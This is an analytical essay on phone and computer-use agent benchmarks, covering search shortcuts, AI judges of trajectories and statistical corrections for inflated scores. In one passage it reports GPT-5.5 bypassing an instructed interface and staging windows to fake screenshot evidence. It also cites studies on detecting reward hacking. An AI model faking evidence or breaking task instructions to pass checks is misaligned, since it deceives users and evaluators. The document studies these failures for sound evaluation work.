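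The researchers mark higher values as better for both measures of shortcut use, but a high call count isn't an achievement in itself. GLM-4.5V made only about one call per task. Qwen3-VL-32B made more than three, nearly half of them redundant, and completed 44.6% of the tasks. Call counts are still useful for finding out how an agent worked.

### Shortcuts that agents made themselves

MAS-Bench also tested whether agents could make their own shortcuts from earlier runs. The same agent, T3A, then attempted half of the tasks with each set of shortcuts.

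| Shortcuts available | Success rate | Calls that worked | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 189 |
| Ready-made | 52% | 100% | 152 |
| Replays of whole tasks | 34% | 10% | 245 |
| Replays of parts of tasks | 43% | 73% | 237 |
| Steps that find buttons by description | 38% | 75% | 216 |
| Made by the agent MobileAgent-E | 49% | 71% | 225 |

A replay repeats recorded taps at fixed positions, so it fails when a button has moved. Replays of whole tasks worked only one time in ten. Shortcuts that describe a target, such as "the search button", and find it on the current screen worked much more often. They also reduced the number of steps on completed tasks, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without shortcuts.

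Of the four agent-made shortcut collections, only MobileAgent-E's raised the success rate, by six percentage points, or about four of the 69 tasks. All four increased the average time per task.

In another test, the researchers left only irrelevant shortcuts in the prompt for 23 cross-app tasks. All five models did worse than they had with no shortcuts. GLM-4.5V completed 12 tasks, down from 13. Qwen3-VL-4B made about 2.5 calls to irrelevant shortcuts per task and completed three tasks, down from nine.

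This may be the closest controlled parallel to the drop that Zhang and colleagues reported in apps without AI search. In both cases, some agents kept trying a quick route that didn't work. The parallel isn't exact, because the prompt listed the irrelevant shortcuts, while nobody had suggested the search box to GPT-5 or Gemini.

### The case for taking the fastest route

Someone who asks an agent to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet has no reason to prefer that it click on each cell. Skipping that step saves time and leaves fewer chances for a missed click.

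*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the command line deserves the same standing as the screen on phones. In its example, an agent using commands deletes a video in three steps by listing the files, removing the right one and listing them again, while a screen-based agent takes seven. On the benchmark AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of tasks through commands alone, compared with 69.3% for the best screen-based agent that the researchers ran themselves. The two agents used different models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of using commands instead of the screen.

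They also wrote 45 types of task that suit commands better than taps, such as deleting every file of one kind or finding out which apps can see the phone's location. The coding agents completed 61–69% of these and the screen-based agents 22–33%. Because they chose the tasks to favor commands, the gap is weak evidence about phone use in general. Still, people want these things done, and a benchmark that required taps would not measure an agent's ability to do them with commands.

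Using commands instead of the screen can be faster but less reliable. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two methods on 343 desktop tasks. With commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task and completed 67.2% of the tasks. Through the screen, it averaged 622 seconds and completed 73.0%.

Mixing the two routes can cause its own errors. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, an agent edited a document's file directly and then opened it in LibreOffice, which still showed the old text. The agent concluded that its edit had failed and, while redoing it, overwrote the correct file with an outdated one. An agent that skips the interface still has to check that the user will see the right result there.

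### The case for counting only interface skill

The opposing argument is that people who see a result on a computer-use benchmark will often assume the model is good at clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. Epoch AI warns that an improvement on OSWorld may come mainly from better terminal use. Someone who gives the model a program it can't control through commands may therefore be disappointed.

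In their phone experiments on the MobileWorld benchmark, Gu and colleagues gave their agents tools that could query the database behind an app and run commands on its server. This route depends on the test environment, where the researchers control the server. Booking.com doesn't give a customer's agent access to its database, so a score earned with these tools can't predict how the agent would do there.

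People and AI models also tried to work out command-line solutions for as many tasks as possible, and found them for 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and 101 of the 117 in MobileWorld. The remaining tasks included reading a receipt in a photo, drawing by hand, and finding details that appear only on the app's screen, such as the total in a shopping cart. An agent that had never learned to use a screen would fail these tasks, however good it was with commands.

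Li and colleagues designed their own benchmark of 114 tasks, each of which requires both the interface and commands or code. Agents restricted to one of the two completed at most 3.5% of the tasks, while the best agent with both completed 41.2%. An AI judge reviews the whole trajectory and gives no credit if it finds strong evidence of any of nine forbidden shortcuts, such as faked screenshots. This review lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 53.5% under an outcome check to 33.3%.

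In one of the runs that scored zero, the task was to reorder the sections of a document with LibreOffice's Navigator panel and provide screenshots of the panel in use. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly and then staged other windows for the screenshots. The direct edit broke an explicit instruction about how to do the task, and the staged screenshots gave the user false evidence. One can defend shortcuts that serve the user without defending either act. An agent that types a hotel request into a search box isn't faking evidence, and it breaks an instruction only if the user or the benchmark has ruled out using search.

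### What the score is supposed to show

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. A high score earned through AI search is evidence that an agent can find suitable hotels in that app, but not that it can operate date pickers and filters. The score doesn't show that the agent can't operate them, either, because it may not have needed to. GPT-5.5, for example, did about equally well on OSWorld with and without the screen.

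How well an agent does in other apps also depends on what it does when the shortcut is missing. Judging by the test with irrelevant shortcuts, GLM-4.5V would have been a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar app and Qwen3-VL-4B a poor one. Their scores with useful shortcuts wouldn't have fully shown this difference.

The search shortcut in the MobiFlow test mainly weakens claims about interface skill and about how agents would do in other apps. Zhang and colleagues used the scores to compare agents, and readers could easily take the ranking as a measure of skill at using apps. For a customer who uses only apps with AI search, the higher completion rates of GPT-5 and Gemini were a real advantage.

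*MAS-Bench* avoids most of this confusion by publishing both results for the same agent. MobileAgentV2 scores 63.3% in apps with reliable prepared shortcuts and 35.2% with the interface alone. For an app with no useful shortcuts, the lower figure is the better guide, though it may still be too high if the agent wastes steps on shortcuts that don't apply.

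## AndroidDaily and MobiFlow 2026: checking how a task was done

MAS-Bench could measure how much its shortcuts helped because they were prepared for the benchmark and could be left out. The company that runs a live app controls its AI search, so benchmark designers can't remove it as easily. They can instead check the route an agent took. AndroidDaily does this in live apps by having an AI model review the whole trajectory. MobiFlow 2026 uses recorded screens, so an agent can follow only the routes in the recordings.

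### Written rules for live apps

The Chinese company StepFun released AndroidDaily in May 2026. According to Sui and colleagues, the scoring rules for 226 of its 350 tasks contain three or more conditions. A search box that handles conditions would save the most work on tasks like these. The agents used real phones and had one attempt of up to 60 actions at each task.

Each task comes with a written guideline in three parts:

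- **Operational obligations** cover the item the agent has to find, the conditions it has to respect and any operations the task can't do without.
- **Output quality** sets a standard for anything the agent produces, such as a summary or a comparison.
- **Negative constraints** list what the agent must not do, such as paying for an order that the user only asked to preview.

The evaluator, GRADE, applies the guideline in two stages. In the evidence stage, an AI model goes through the run step by step and notes the agent's actions, the facts it can confirm, the item the agent has chosen and anything that blocks the task. It leaves out uninformative steps and compiles the rest into a shorter record, so a price that appeared on only one screen is still available at the end.

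In the verdict stage, the model compares this record with the three parts of the guideline. Fixed rules settle conflicts. For example, a run that otherwise looks complete can fail if the agent never cleared an obstacle.

GRADE has screenshots of the whole run, so it could find a long query in a search box. Whether the query counts against the agent depends on the task's obligations. Sui and colleagues intend these to apply "regardless of the specific execution path taken", which suggests that an AI search would satisfy many of them. Some of the apps had AI features, since an AI response caused the missed tap described earlier. But the researchers don't report how often agents typed whole requests.

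### Wording a rule for the hotel task

Suppose a guideline for the Hong Kong hotel task should catch agents that skip the price and rating filters and never check those conditions in any other way. Here are three possible wordings, all invented:

- **Filter rule:** "The agent sets the price and rating limits in the filter panel."
- **Result rule:** "The agent opens a Hong Kong hotel that costs at most $150 a night and has a rating of at least 4."
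- **Evidence rule:** "Before the agent stops, the screens show that the chosen hotel is in Hong Kong, has a room from 25 to 28 November for at most $150 a night, and has a rating of at least 4. Active filters and details on the hotel's page count as evidence. Text in the search box does not."

Like the strict milestone graph in the earlier example, the filter rule fails an agent that used AI search, even if the agent then confirmed the price and rating on the hotel's page. The result rule accepts any route, even a lucky pick, and does not check the dates.

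An agent can satisfy the evidence rule by using either the filters or an AI search whose results are checked. It fails if it opens a hotel without ever bringing up the price for the right nights. The rule's last sentence guards against copied words, which could have satisfied the text checks in MobiFlow 2025.

Even under the evidence rule, an agent can pass without using the evidence if the hotel's page happens to show all of it, because screenshots only record what was visible. The agent's written reasoning could help show whether it used the evidence, if the benchmark records that reasoning.

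A request for the cheapest suitable hotel needs a stricter rule, since a single hotel's page doesn't show whether another suitable hotel costs less. The rule could require either that the results be sorted by price or that the screens show the agent compared all the matching hotels.

The filter rule is still the right choice for testing whether agents can use the filter panel, but the task should then tell the agent to use the panel. Otherwise, the agent can fail for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

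### How often GRADE is wrong

To test GRADE, Sui and colleagues labelled 879 runs by hand in three rounds of review and compared the labels with GRADE's verdicts.

| | Evidence stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs passed | 185 | 188 |
| Successful runs failed | 28 | 25 |
| Failed runs passed | 106 | 86 |
| Failed runs failed | 560 | 580 |
| Agreement with human labels | 84.76% | 87.37% |

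The verdict stage's main effect is to reduce false positives, the failed runs that GRADE passes, from 106 to 86. That is still a lot, because only 213 of the 879 runs succeeded. The 86 false positives make up 31% of the 274 runs GRADE passed. The agents' success rate is 31.2% by GRADE's count and 24.2% by the human count.

The effect on an agent's score depends on how good the agent is. If s is its true success rate and GRADE makes errors at the same rates as in this sample, the reported rate is

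0.883s + 0.129(1 − s).

Gemini 3 Flash's reported 62.0% would then correspond to a true rate of about 65%, and UI-TARS-1.5's 42.3% to about 39%. Such errors make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. But the error rates may differ between agents. False positives could be more common for agents that rely on AI search, because the reviewing model tends to miss the silently dropped conditions described earlier.

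GRADE's results depend heavily on the reviewing model. It passed 86 failed runs with Gemini 3 Pro and 279 with the older GPT-4o.

Well-worded guidelines can't make up for a detail that the reviewer misses. Sui and colleagues also had five non-experts judge 100 visually ambiguous runs. Their verdicts matched the expert labels in 49–60% of cases without the guidelines and 56–67% with them. GRADE scored 72% without the guidelines and 73% with them, so they hardly helped it on these runs.

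### One graph from many recorded runs

MobiFlow 2026 has 240 tasks in 20 apps. For each task, people or agents carry out the task in the real app while a tool records every screen and action. *MobiFlow* describes how the researchers turn these recordings into a graph:

1. They label the screens, giving the same label to screens that offer the same next moves.
2. They connect the screens with the recorded actions.
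3. They merge screens that have the same label. The merged screen keeps every action that anyone took from any of the originals.

Suppose one person sets the hotel dates by tapping a calendar, then filters by price before rating. Another picks a ready-made date range, then filters by rating before price. Both routes pass through the unfiltered results page. Once the routes are merged, an agent can set the dates like the first person and the filters like the second, although nobody recorded that combination.

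The method is practical because few of the elements on a screen matter for any one task. The researchers counted an average of 55.8 interactive elements per screen, of which only 1.7 were relevant to a given task. Over five steps, that means about 14 routes instead of 540 million. Posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes around 15 steps, and the researchers say seven recordings covered every valid route. Making the recordings, then building and checking the graph, took less than ten minutes.

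The 2025 test ran agents in live apps, then checked the runs against milestone graphs. Here the graph replaces the app. If the agent tries an action that isn't in the graph, the software leaves the screen unchanged, shows a blank screen or displays a prompt written for the task.

Besides the success rate, the benchmark has three measures of what happened along the way:

completion rate = 1 − (steps from the closest screen reached to the goal) / (steps from the start to the goal)

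coverage rate = screens visited / screens in the graph

action match rate = instructed steps followed / instructed steps given

Distances are along the shortest path. (The formula printed in the paper omits the "1 −", but the description beside it makes clear that the measure is progress towards the goal.)

On the hotel task, the goal might be the filtered results page, twelve actions from the start. An agent that completes the eight search actions but gets stuck at the filters is four actions short, so its completion rate is 1 − 4/12, or 67%. If the graph has 16 screens and the agent visited nine of them, its coverage is 56%. If the instruction listed four steps and the agent followed three, its action match rate is 75%.

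High coverage isn't necessarily good, because an efficient agent doesn't need to visit the alternative routes. The highest coverage on the everyday tasks was only 37.5%.

### The search shortcut on recorded screens

The graph isn't connected to a live search engine, so an agent that types the whole hotel request into the search box gains nothing unless a recorded run used the same shortcut. The score therefore excludes the benefit of live AI search, which makes the benchmark useful for testing interface skill.

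The graph also blocks every other unrecorded route. An agent might reopen a recent search or tap a banner for cheap Hong Kong hotels. Either could work in the real app, but on the recorded screens both fail in the same way as a missed tap. The success rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent tried the search shortcut, found a better route or made a mistake. Researchers would have to read the trajectories to find out.

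*MobiFlow* notes that most models fall back on keyword searches for unusual tasks, sometimes overlooking information already on the page. This is only weak evidence for the behavior that Zhang and colleagues reported, because *MobiFlow* doesn't name the models and searching for a few keywords isn't the same as typing the whole request.

The action match rate offers a better clue about why agents take the shortcut. Some tasks list the steps the agent should follow. GPT-5, which favored the search box in the 2025 test, had the highest match rate at 71.4%, ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 at 63.1%, so it could evidently follow a prescribed route most of the time. It may therefore have chosen the search box in the earlier test even though it could manage the longer route. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed only 55.3% of the steps, so the argument is weaker for that model.

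### Whole requests in ProBench

*ProBench* offers a clearer parallel to the 2025 observation. It tested agents on more than 200 tasks in 34 live Chinese and English apps. When a page offered no direct way forward, the agents tended to type the entire instruction into the search box to try to get the result in a single step.

In one task, the agent had to open a currency converter and find out how many euros 100 Hong Kong dollars would buy. Most models typed the question into the search box instead of finding the converter and entering the amount. The researchers call this "oversimplified task planning" and say it may work for simple tasks but is generally inadequate for complex ones.

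GUI-R1-3B, a small GUI-specialised model, did the same in the payment app Alipay. Zhang and colleagues had described this shortcut only in GPT-5 and Gemini, but evidently some specialised models use it too. A comparison between general-purpose and GUI-specialised models therefore can't assume that only one group uses it.

*ProBench* doesn't count these runs or compare apps with and without AI search. It supports the claim that agents type whole requests, but not that this raises their scores.

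### What process checks get wrong

Designers want process checks because the final screen may not show how the agent did the task. In *ProBench*, for example, if the task is to buy the cheapest wireless mouse, the final screen shows a mouse ready for purchase whether or not the agent sorted by price. The benchmark therefore gives its AI judge a written list of the agent's actions as well as the last screenshot.

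The extra information makes judging harder. The judge was right 96.0% of the time on tasks it could settle from the last screen. On tasks that required a process check, it was right 89.7% of the time when software described each tap from the screen's structure, and 94.1% when an AI model compared the screenshots before and after each tap. The main experiments used the software descriptions, the less accurate method.

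The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 45.6% of the final-screen tasks but only 27.9% of the process tasks. Even if every judging error counted against the agent, errors at the measured rate would explain at most about ten points of this gap.

The judge's instructions are to look for operations such as sorting and filtering. When an AI search applies a price limit internally, there is no filter tap for the judge to find, so a run that met every condition could still fail.

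Rules about what the screen must show can give the agent more freedom. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules for 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. To change a profile picture to a random one, the agent must tap "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", but it can reach those buttons by any path. For a subway route, the public transport tab must be active and the two stations must appear in the start and destination fields.

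The subway rule is close to the one the hotel task needs. Entering the station names in a general search box wouldn't satisfy the subway rule, but an AI search that opened the correct route page would.

People then checked the verdicts on UI-TARS-1.5's runs. The rules had wrongly failed 22 of 556 successful runs and wrongly passed 5 of 524 failed ones. These error rates, 4% and 1%, are far below GRADE's 12% and 13%. But Wu and colleagues had corrected their rules using sample runs by the same model, so the rules already allowed for its usual routes. They might wrongly fail more successful runs by an agent that takes different routes.

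Listing the acceptable actions in advance also has drawbacks. The multi-path method of Im and colleagues avoids most of the error of single-path scoring. It gave one agent an overall success rate of 33.97%, close to the 32.27% that human evaluators gave it.

The multi-path method closely matches the human evaluators overall, but it has a large error on the tasks with the most crowded screens, where it gave 47.91% and the evaluators gave 17.36%. Every acceptable action leads to the next screen of a default route, which tends to be short, so an agent that would have strayed in the real app is returned to that route each time.

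This also prevents the search shortcut from saving steps, because the agent may still have to open the date picker on the next recorded screen. A single unlisted action fails the whole task, so the score also doesn't measure how well an agent recovers.

Im and colleagues chose this design because recording every valid route would have taken too much work. They estimated that annotators would have had to visit about 6,533 pages instead of 991.

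An AI judge that checks a run goal by goal can be less accurate than one that looks only at the outcome. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods, each with five AI models, on 931 human-labelled phone runs. A method that splits the task into necessary subgoals and checks each one was 78.1% to 83.7% accurate, depending on the model. A simpler method, prompted to judge the outcome and "not the path taken", was 84.9% to 90.9% accurate.

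The comparison favors the simpler method because the human labels recorded only whether the task succeeded. An AI model wrote the subgoals, and a poor list would hurt the score. AndroidDaily's prepared guidelines may avoid that problem.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the runs that at least four of five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of the 48 misjudged runs were successes marked as failures. With a Qwen model, 71 of 78 were failures marked as successes, often because the judge missed a condition such as the "nearest" parking lot. A judge this lenient would probably pass an AI search that dropped the rating limit, while a stricter one might reject a valid but unfamiliar route.

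Outcome checks can also reject valid routes, as the OSWorld-Verified scripts did. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes another review of those scripts, using runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One annotator found 37 successful runs that the scripts had marked as failures, and the other found 35. In one of these runs, the agent had used shell commands instead of the interface.

### Why the ranking reverses

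Gemini 3 Flash and UI-TARS-1.5 took both AndroidDaily and MobiFlow 2026, and each won once.

| Success rate | AndroidDaily (live apps) | MobiFlow 2026 (recorded screens) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3% | 60.4% |

The MobiFlow figures are for its everyday tasks and come from the paper's results table. In one place, the paper's text gives 60.4 as the completion rate of another model, GUI-Owl, but the introduction agrees with the table.

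A shortcut effect would produce this pattern. Gemini could use AI search in the live apps and would lose that advantage on recorded screens, while a model that relied on menus and filters would lose less. Easier tasks alone can't explain the reversal, because they should have raised both scores, and Gemini's fell by 22 points.

There are several other explanations, however. AndroidDaily used a large closed-source version of UI-TARS-1.5, while MobiFlow 2026 used a version with eight billion parameters. The set-ups also differed on the recorded screens, where Gemini chose from numbered boxes that another program had drawn around the buttons, while UI-TARS used its own software.

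General-purpose models may also lose marks for finding new routes when a benchmark relies on recorded screens. *MobiFlow* found that, over repeated runs of the same tasks, general-purpose models took more varied paths than specialised ones and their completion rates fluctuated more. An agent that varies its path more is more likely to try something that isn't in the graph, even if it never types a whole request into a search box.

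Sui and colleagues credit much of the general-purpose models' lead in live apps to recovery from errors. Recorded screens offer less opportunity to recover, because a wrong action often leaves the agent where it was. But another *MobiFlow* result doesn't fit this explanation well. On tasks with pop-ups and other interruptions, UI-TARS had a completion rate of 74.5% and Gemini 58.4%. UI-TARS's 16-point lead was almost the same as on the everyday tasks, although better recovery should have helped Gemini catch up. Recorded interruptions may be easier to handle than real ones.

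UI-TARS didn't lead on every kind of recorded task. Gemini's completion rate was slightly higher, at 64.7% against 63.1%, when the instructions contained typing errors, emojis or a mixture of languages. The two were almost level on tasks that tested whether an agent could back out of a wrong path. Gemini had no live AI search on any of these tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can remove UI-TARS's lead.

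General-purpose models don't always do better on live apps either. A seven-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.0% of the basic tasks in *MobileBench-OL*, while GPT-4o completed only 30.3%. GPT-4o is much older than Gemini 3 Flash, so its low score may be due more to its age than to the apps.

The judge could also have favored Gemini, because the version of GRADE that Sui and colleagues validated runs on Gemini 3 Pro. Wang and colleagues found that AI judges did not generally favor agents from their own model family, but they tested this only for Qwen and GPT models.

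AndroidDaily's results also hint that AI search handled some of the conditions for general-purpose models. Between tasks with at most two conditions and tasks with three or more, success rates fell by 16–37% of their starting value for general-purpose models and by 34–57% for specialised models. A search shortcut could explain the smaller falls, but so could general-purpose models being better at keeping track of conditions without search.

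## Detecting the search shortcut and correcting a score

Comparing two benchmarks can't separate the search shortcut from other explanations, because the apps, tasks and judges all change at once. A benchmark designer can isolate it by running the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with AI search available and once with it blocked. Nobody appears to have published such a test for in-app AI search, but researchers have developed most of the methods for related problems. A full procedure could have six steps:

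1. Type a few long requests into each app by hand and note which apps apply all the conditions.
2. Run the agent with every route open, saving each screen, tap and query.
3. Look for signs of the shortcut in the logs and check the flagged runs by hand.
4. Block AI search and rerun every task in the apps that have it.
5. Count the tasks that changed from success to failure, and those that changed from failure to success.
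6. Publish the scores from both runs.

The logs show how often the agent took the shortcut. Only the rerun shows how much of the score depended on it.

### Signs in the logs

The most direct sign of the shortcut is a search query that contains most of the task. The hotel task specifies a city, dates, a price limit and a rating, and software can count how many of these four details the agent typed into a search box at once. The query "Hong Kong" contains only one of the four details in the full request. Counting details is more reliable than counting matching words, because an agent may shorten or translate the request.

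This count gives false positives on tasks that people would also do by typing. *ProBench*, for example, includes searching for the basketball player Klay Thompson in ESPN and looking up the weather in Sydney in Chrome, where an agent that types all the details is doing what the task asks. Text typed in other fields can also match the instruction, because an agent told to send the message "running late" has to type those words. The count should therefore cover only text typed in search boxes, and only details that the app has a separate control for.

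An agent that skips the menus also takes far fewer steps than a person. The step ratio, the agent's steps divided by the human's, is a standard measure in benchmarks such as MobileBench-OL, by Wu and colleagues. In AppSim-Bench, Feng and colleagues calculate it only for successful runs. This excludes runs where the agent gives up early, which also have few steps. The averages for their 19 agents ranged from 1.56 to 4.60, so a successful run with a ratio of 0.3 would stand out.

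However, a low ratio can have causes other than the search shortcut. The agent may have tapped a recommended hotel, steps may have been counted differently, or the person who set the reference may have taken a long route.

Finally, the log can show that the agent never touched the date picker or filter panel. After each tap, a tool in *ProBench* finds the smallest clickable element at that point and records the element's text and description. If both are empty, it records the element's internal name, which might be "filter_icon". A designer can list the controls that each task normally needs and check this record for them.

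An untouched control doesn't prove that the agent used search instead. The app may have opened with the right dates, or the agent may have checked the price on each hotel's page. The agent may also have ignored the condition. In one *ProBench* run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the cheapest goggles, but it scrolled through the page without sorting by price and decided it had found them. Unlabelled icons also cause false alarms, because the tool may not recognise a filter button that the agent did tap.

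The table shows how these signs apply to four invented runs of the hotel task. The ordinary route takes 12 steps and opening a hotel adds one, so the human reference is 13 steps.

| Run | Details in one query | Step ratio | Date picker and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 1 of 4 | 13/13 = 1.00 | Used |
| Whole request typed, AI search works | 4 of 4 | 4/13 = 0.31 | Not used |
| Whole request typed, search fails, agent takes the ordinary route | 4 of 4 | 17/13 = 1.31 | Used |
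| Agent taps a banner for cheap Hong Kong hotels | 0 of 4 | 2/13 = 0.15 | Not used |

The banner run has the lowest step ratio, although the agent typed nothing. The run where search failed has the highest, because the agent had to start again. A reasonable rule is to record an attempted shortcut when one query contains at least half of the details. If the agent then succeeds without using the matching controls, the run counts as a shortcut success. The step ratio can help choose which runs to check by hand.

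Using an AI model to look for shortcuts instead may be unreliable. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could recognise reward hacking, where an agent earns credit by exploiting flaws in a test. Given the task, the trajectory and the result, the model was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the real cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

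The model had no record of how the scoring software reached its result. This matters less for the search shortcut, because the query is visible on the screen. A model would probably do better if it only had to copy out each query and list the controls the agent used. The designer should still compare a sample of its answers with human labels.

The agent's written reasoning is also incomplete evidence of a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two AI judges had labelled as reward hacking. The agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in only 59% of those runs.

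### Why comparing apps isn't enough

Suppose an agent solves 70% of the tasks in apps with AI search and 35% in other apps. Search may not be the cause of this 35-point gap, because scores can vary by that much between apps for other reasons.

AnyAppBench measures this variation by keeping the task the same and changing the app. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 task templates in ten categories, such as calendars, maps and contacts. They tested each template in several apps from its category, covering 52 apps and 520 combinations of task and app. For example, the task of setting an alarm for 6:00 PM has the same instruction and success condition in every clock app, and software written for each app checks whether the alarm is set.

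Eleven of the apps came from the older benchmark AndroidWorld, and 41 were new. The 11 agents that worked from the instruction alone, without a separate model to locate buttons, completed 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Some agents may have had more practice with the original apps, since developers had tuned several of the agents on AndroidWorld tasks. Agents could similarly do better in apps with AI search if those apps come from large companies and more of their screens were in the training data.

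Differences between individual apps were much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all 30 runs in Google Clock but in none of 30 in Chrono, another clock app. When a second model located the buttons for it, Gemini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs in Chrono. Its difficulty was therefore probably tapping the right place, and AI search is unlikely to have mattered for setting alarms and timers. Tran and colleagues compared the apps' layouts, labels and gestures when choosing them, but did not sort them by type of search.

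AppSim-Bench simulates the kinds of commercial app that often offer AI search, but Feng and colleagues don't describe AI search in any of the copies. Their construction log for Uber Eats lists the corrections to the search page as live input, a clear button and results. The copies probably have only ordinary search, yet the scores vary widely.

| Success rate | Amap copy | Ctrip copy | Booking.com copy | WhatsApp copy |
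|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.6% | 65.7% | 44.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 80.0% | 56.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 17.1% | 28.0% | 5.0% |

The tasks differ between these apps, but task length explains little of the variation in success rates. If Claude Opus 4.7 had solved short, medium and long tasks in each app at its overall average rate for that length, it would have solved about 52% of tasks in Amap (a map app) and 46% in WhatsApp. That is a gap of about 6 points, while the actual gap was 66 points.

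Claude and Gemini did better in the copy of the travel app Ctrip than in the copy of Booking.com, while GPT-5 did worse. Each copy has at most 35 tasks, so chance may explain GPT-5's result. But designers can't assume that one app is easier than another for every agent, so they can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every agent's score.

### Rerunning the tasks with AI search blocked

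A rerun avoids this problem because it compares each app with itself. In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 tasks, 120 in apps with AI search and 80 in apps without it. An agent solves 84 of the 120 and 28 of the 80, so its score is 112/200, or 56%. According to the logs, it used the search shortcut in 50 of its successful runs.

The simplest correction is to count those 50 successes as failures, which leaves 62 out of 200, or 31%. But this assumes that the agent would have failed all 50 tasks without AI search. It may have been able to use the filters and chosen AI search because it was quicker.

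The designer therefore blocks AI search and reruns all 120 tasks, with these results:

| | Solved with AI search blocked | Failed with AI search blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with AI search open | 54 | 30 |
| Failed with AI search open | 4 | 32 |

The agent loses 30 successes and gains 4, so it now solves 58 of the 120 tasks. Adding the 28 successes from the other apps gives 86 out of 200, or 43%. The agent could also solve at least 20 of the 50 shortcut tasks without AI search, so deleting all 50 successes lowered the score too much.

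If b is the number of successes lost, c the number gained and n the number of tasks in the rerun, the inflation on those tasks is

inflation = (b − c) / n = (30 − 4) / 120 = 21.7 percentage points.

Over the whole benchmark, the effect of AI search is 26/200, or 13 points. Comparing apps would have overstated this effect. The agent solved 70% of the tasks in apps with AI search and 35% in the others, but based on the rerun, only 21.7 points of that 35-point gap are due to AI search. The other 13.3 points come from other differences between the apps and tasks.

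The four gains do not necessarily indicate an error. AI search may have ignored the rating condition, which the filter panel would have enforced, and led the agent to an unsuitable hotel. Agents also succeed on some attempts and fail on others for no obvious reason.

Because of this randomness, the designer should rerun the failures as well as the successes. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 120 tasks, two identical test runs will disagree on about 50 of them, with about 25 losses and 25 gains. Rerunning only the successes would reveal the losses but miss the gains that offset them. In the example, it would miss the four gains and give a score of 41% instead of 43%. A second run with AI search open can show how much the results vary by chance.

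Everything except the search should stay the same, including the model, the step limit and the outcome check. Live apps change from day to day, so the two runs of a task should be close together, and the run with AI search blocked should come first on half of the tasks. The designer also needs to clear each app's search history, as *ProBench* did before every run. Otherwise, the agent might tap a query left over from its first attempt.

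Feng and colleagues told the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents that a task usually has several possible routes and that they should "pick the easiest one". The Qwen and Doubao prompts contain no such advice. In an app with AI search, this difference could also lead the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents to take the shortcut more often than the Qwen and Doubao agents.

Each run should allow only one attempt per task. Suppose blocking AI search lowers an agent's chance of success on a task from 80% to 40%. If the agent gets three attempts and needs only one success, its chance falls from 99% to 78%, so the measured drop is only about half as large.

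### How certain the result is

A standard 95% interval for the inflation in a paired test is

(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The numbers above give an interval of 21.7 ± 8.7 points, or roughly 13 to 30. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples would give ± 12.1 points. Pairing the runs narrows the interval because the 86 tasks with the same result in both add no uncertainty about the direction of the change. For the whole benchmark, the interval is 13 ± 5.2 points.

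The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but tasks in one app share the same menus and search software. If an app's AI search is especially good, results on many of its tasks may change together. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) used simulations based on real agent results to test how much such structure matters. It used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the score.

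Resampling only the repeated attempts at each task produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the app configurations as well raised this coverage to 56%. Coverage reached 95% only when the tasks within each app were also resampled.

A paired experiment in AnyAppBench shows how much grouping can widen the margin of error in real data. Tran and colleagues compared runs with and without a list of subgoals in the prompt. Over 2,285 pairs, 265 failures became successes and 193 successes became failures, a gain of 3.2 points. The simple formula gives a margin of ± 1.8 points. The researchers instead resampled whole groups of results, each from one agent in one app, and got an interval of 0.3 to 6.1 points, about 1.6 times as wide as the simple formula's. If grouping had the same effect in the invented example, the inflation would be 21.7 ± 14 points, still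 clearly above zero.

The subgoals raised success in five categories of apps but lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. The benefit of AI search could vary similarly, so designers should also report score inflation for each app or category. With few tasks per app, those figures will be rough.

Small samples need care even for a plain success rate. An agent that succeeds in three out of three runs gets an interval of 100% ± 0 from the most common formula, which is obviously too confident. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

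(p + z²/2R ± z√(p(1 − p)/R + z²/4R²)) / (1 + z²/R),

where p is the success rate, R is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes out of three then give a range from 44% to 100%.

### How to block AI search

The right way to block an app's AI search depends on where the app puts it. If the search has its own button, like Ctrip's assistant in 2025, or its own text field, like Booking.com's Smart Filter, the software that controls the phone can block taps on that button or field. Some apps may also let users turn AI features off in the settings.

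Blocking is harder when one search box handles both kinds of request, as on Amazon. If the AI search runs on its own server, the designer may be able to block that server. Otherwise, the agent's software can check each query before typing it. For the hotel task, it could accept "Hong Kong" but reject any query that contains dates, a price or a rating, and return the message "This search box accepts only a destination." The AI search would stay on but wouldn't receive the conditions that let the agent skip the filters.

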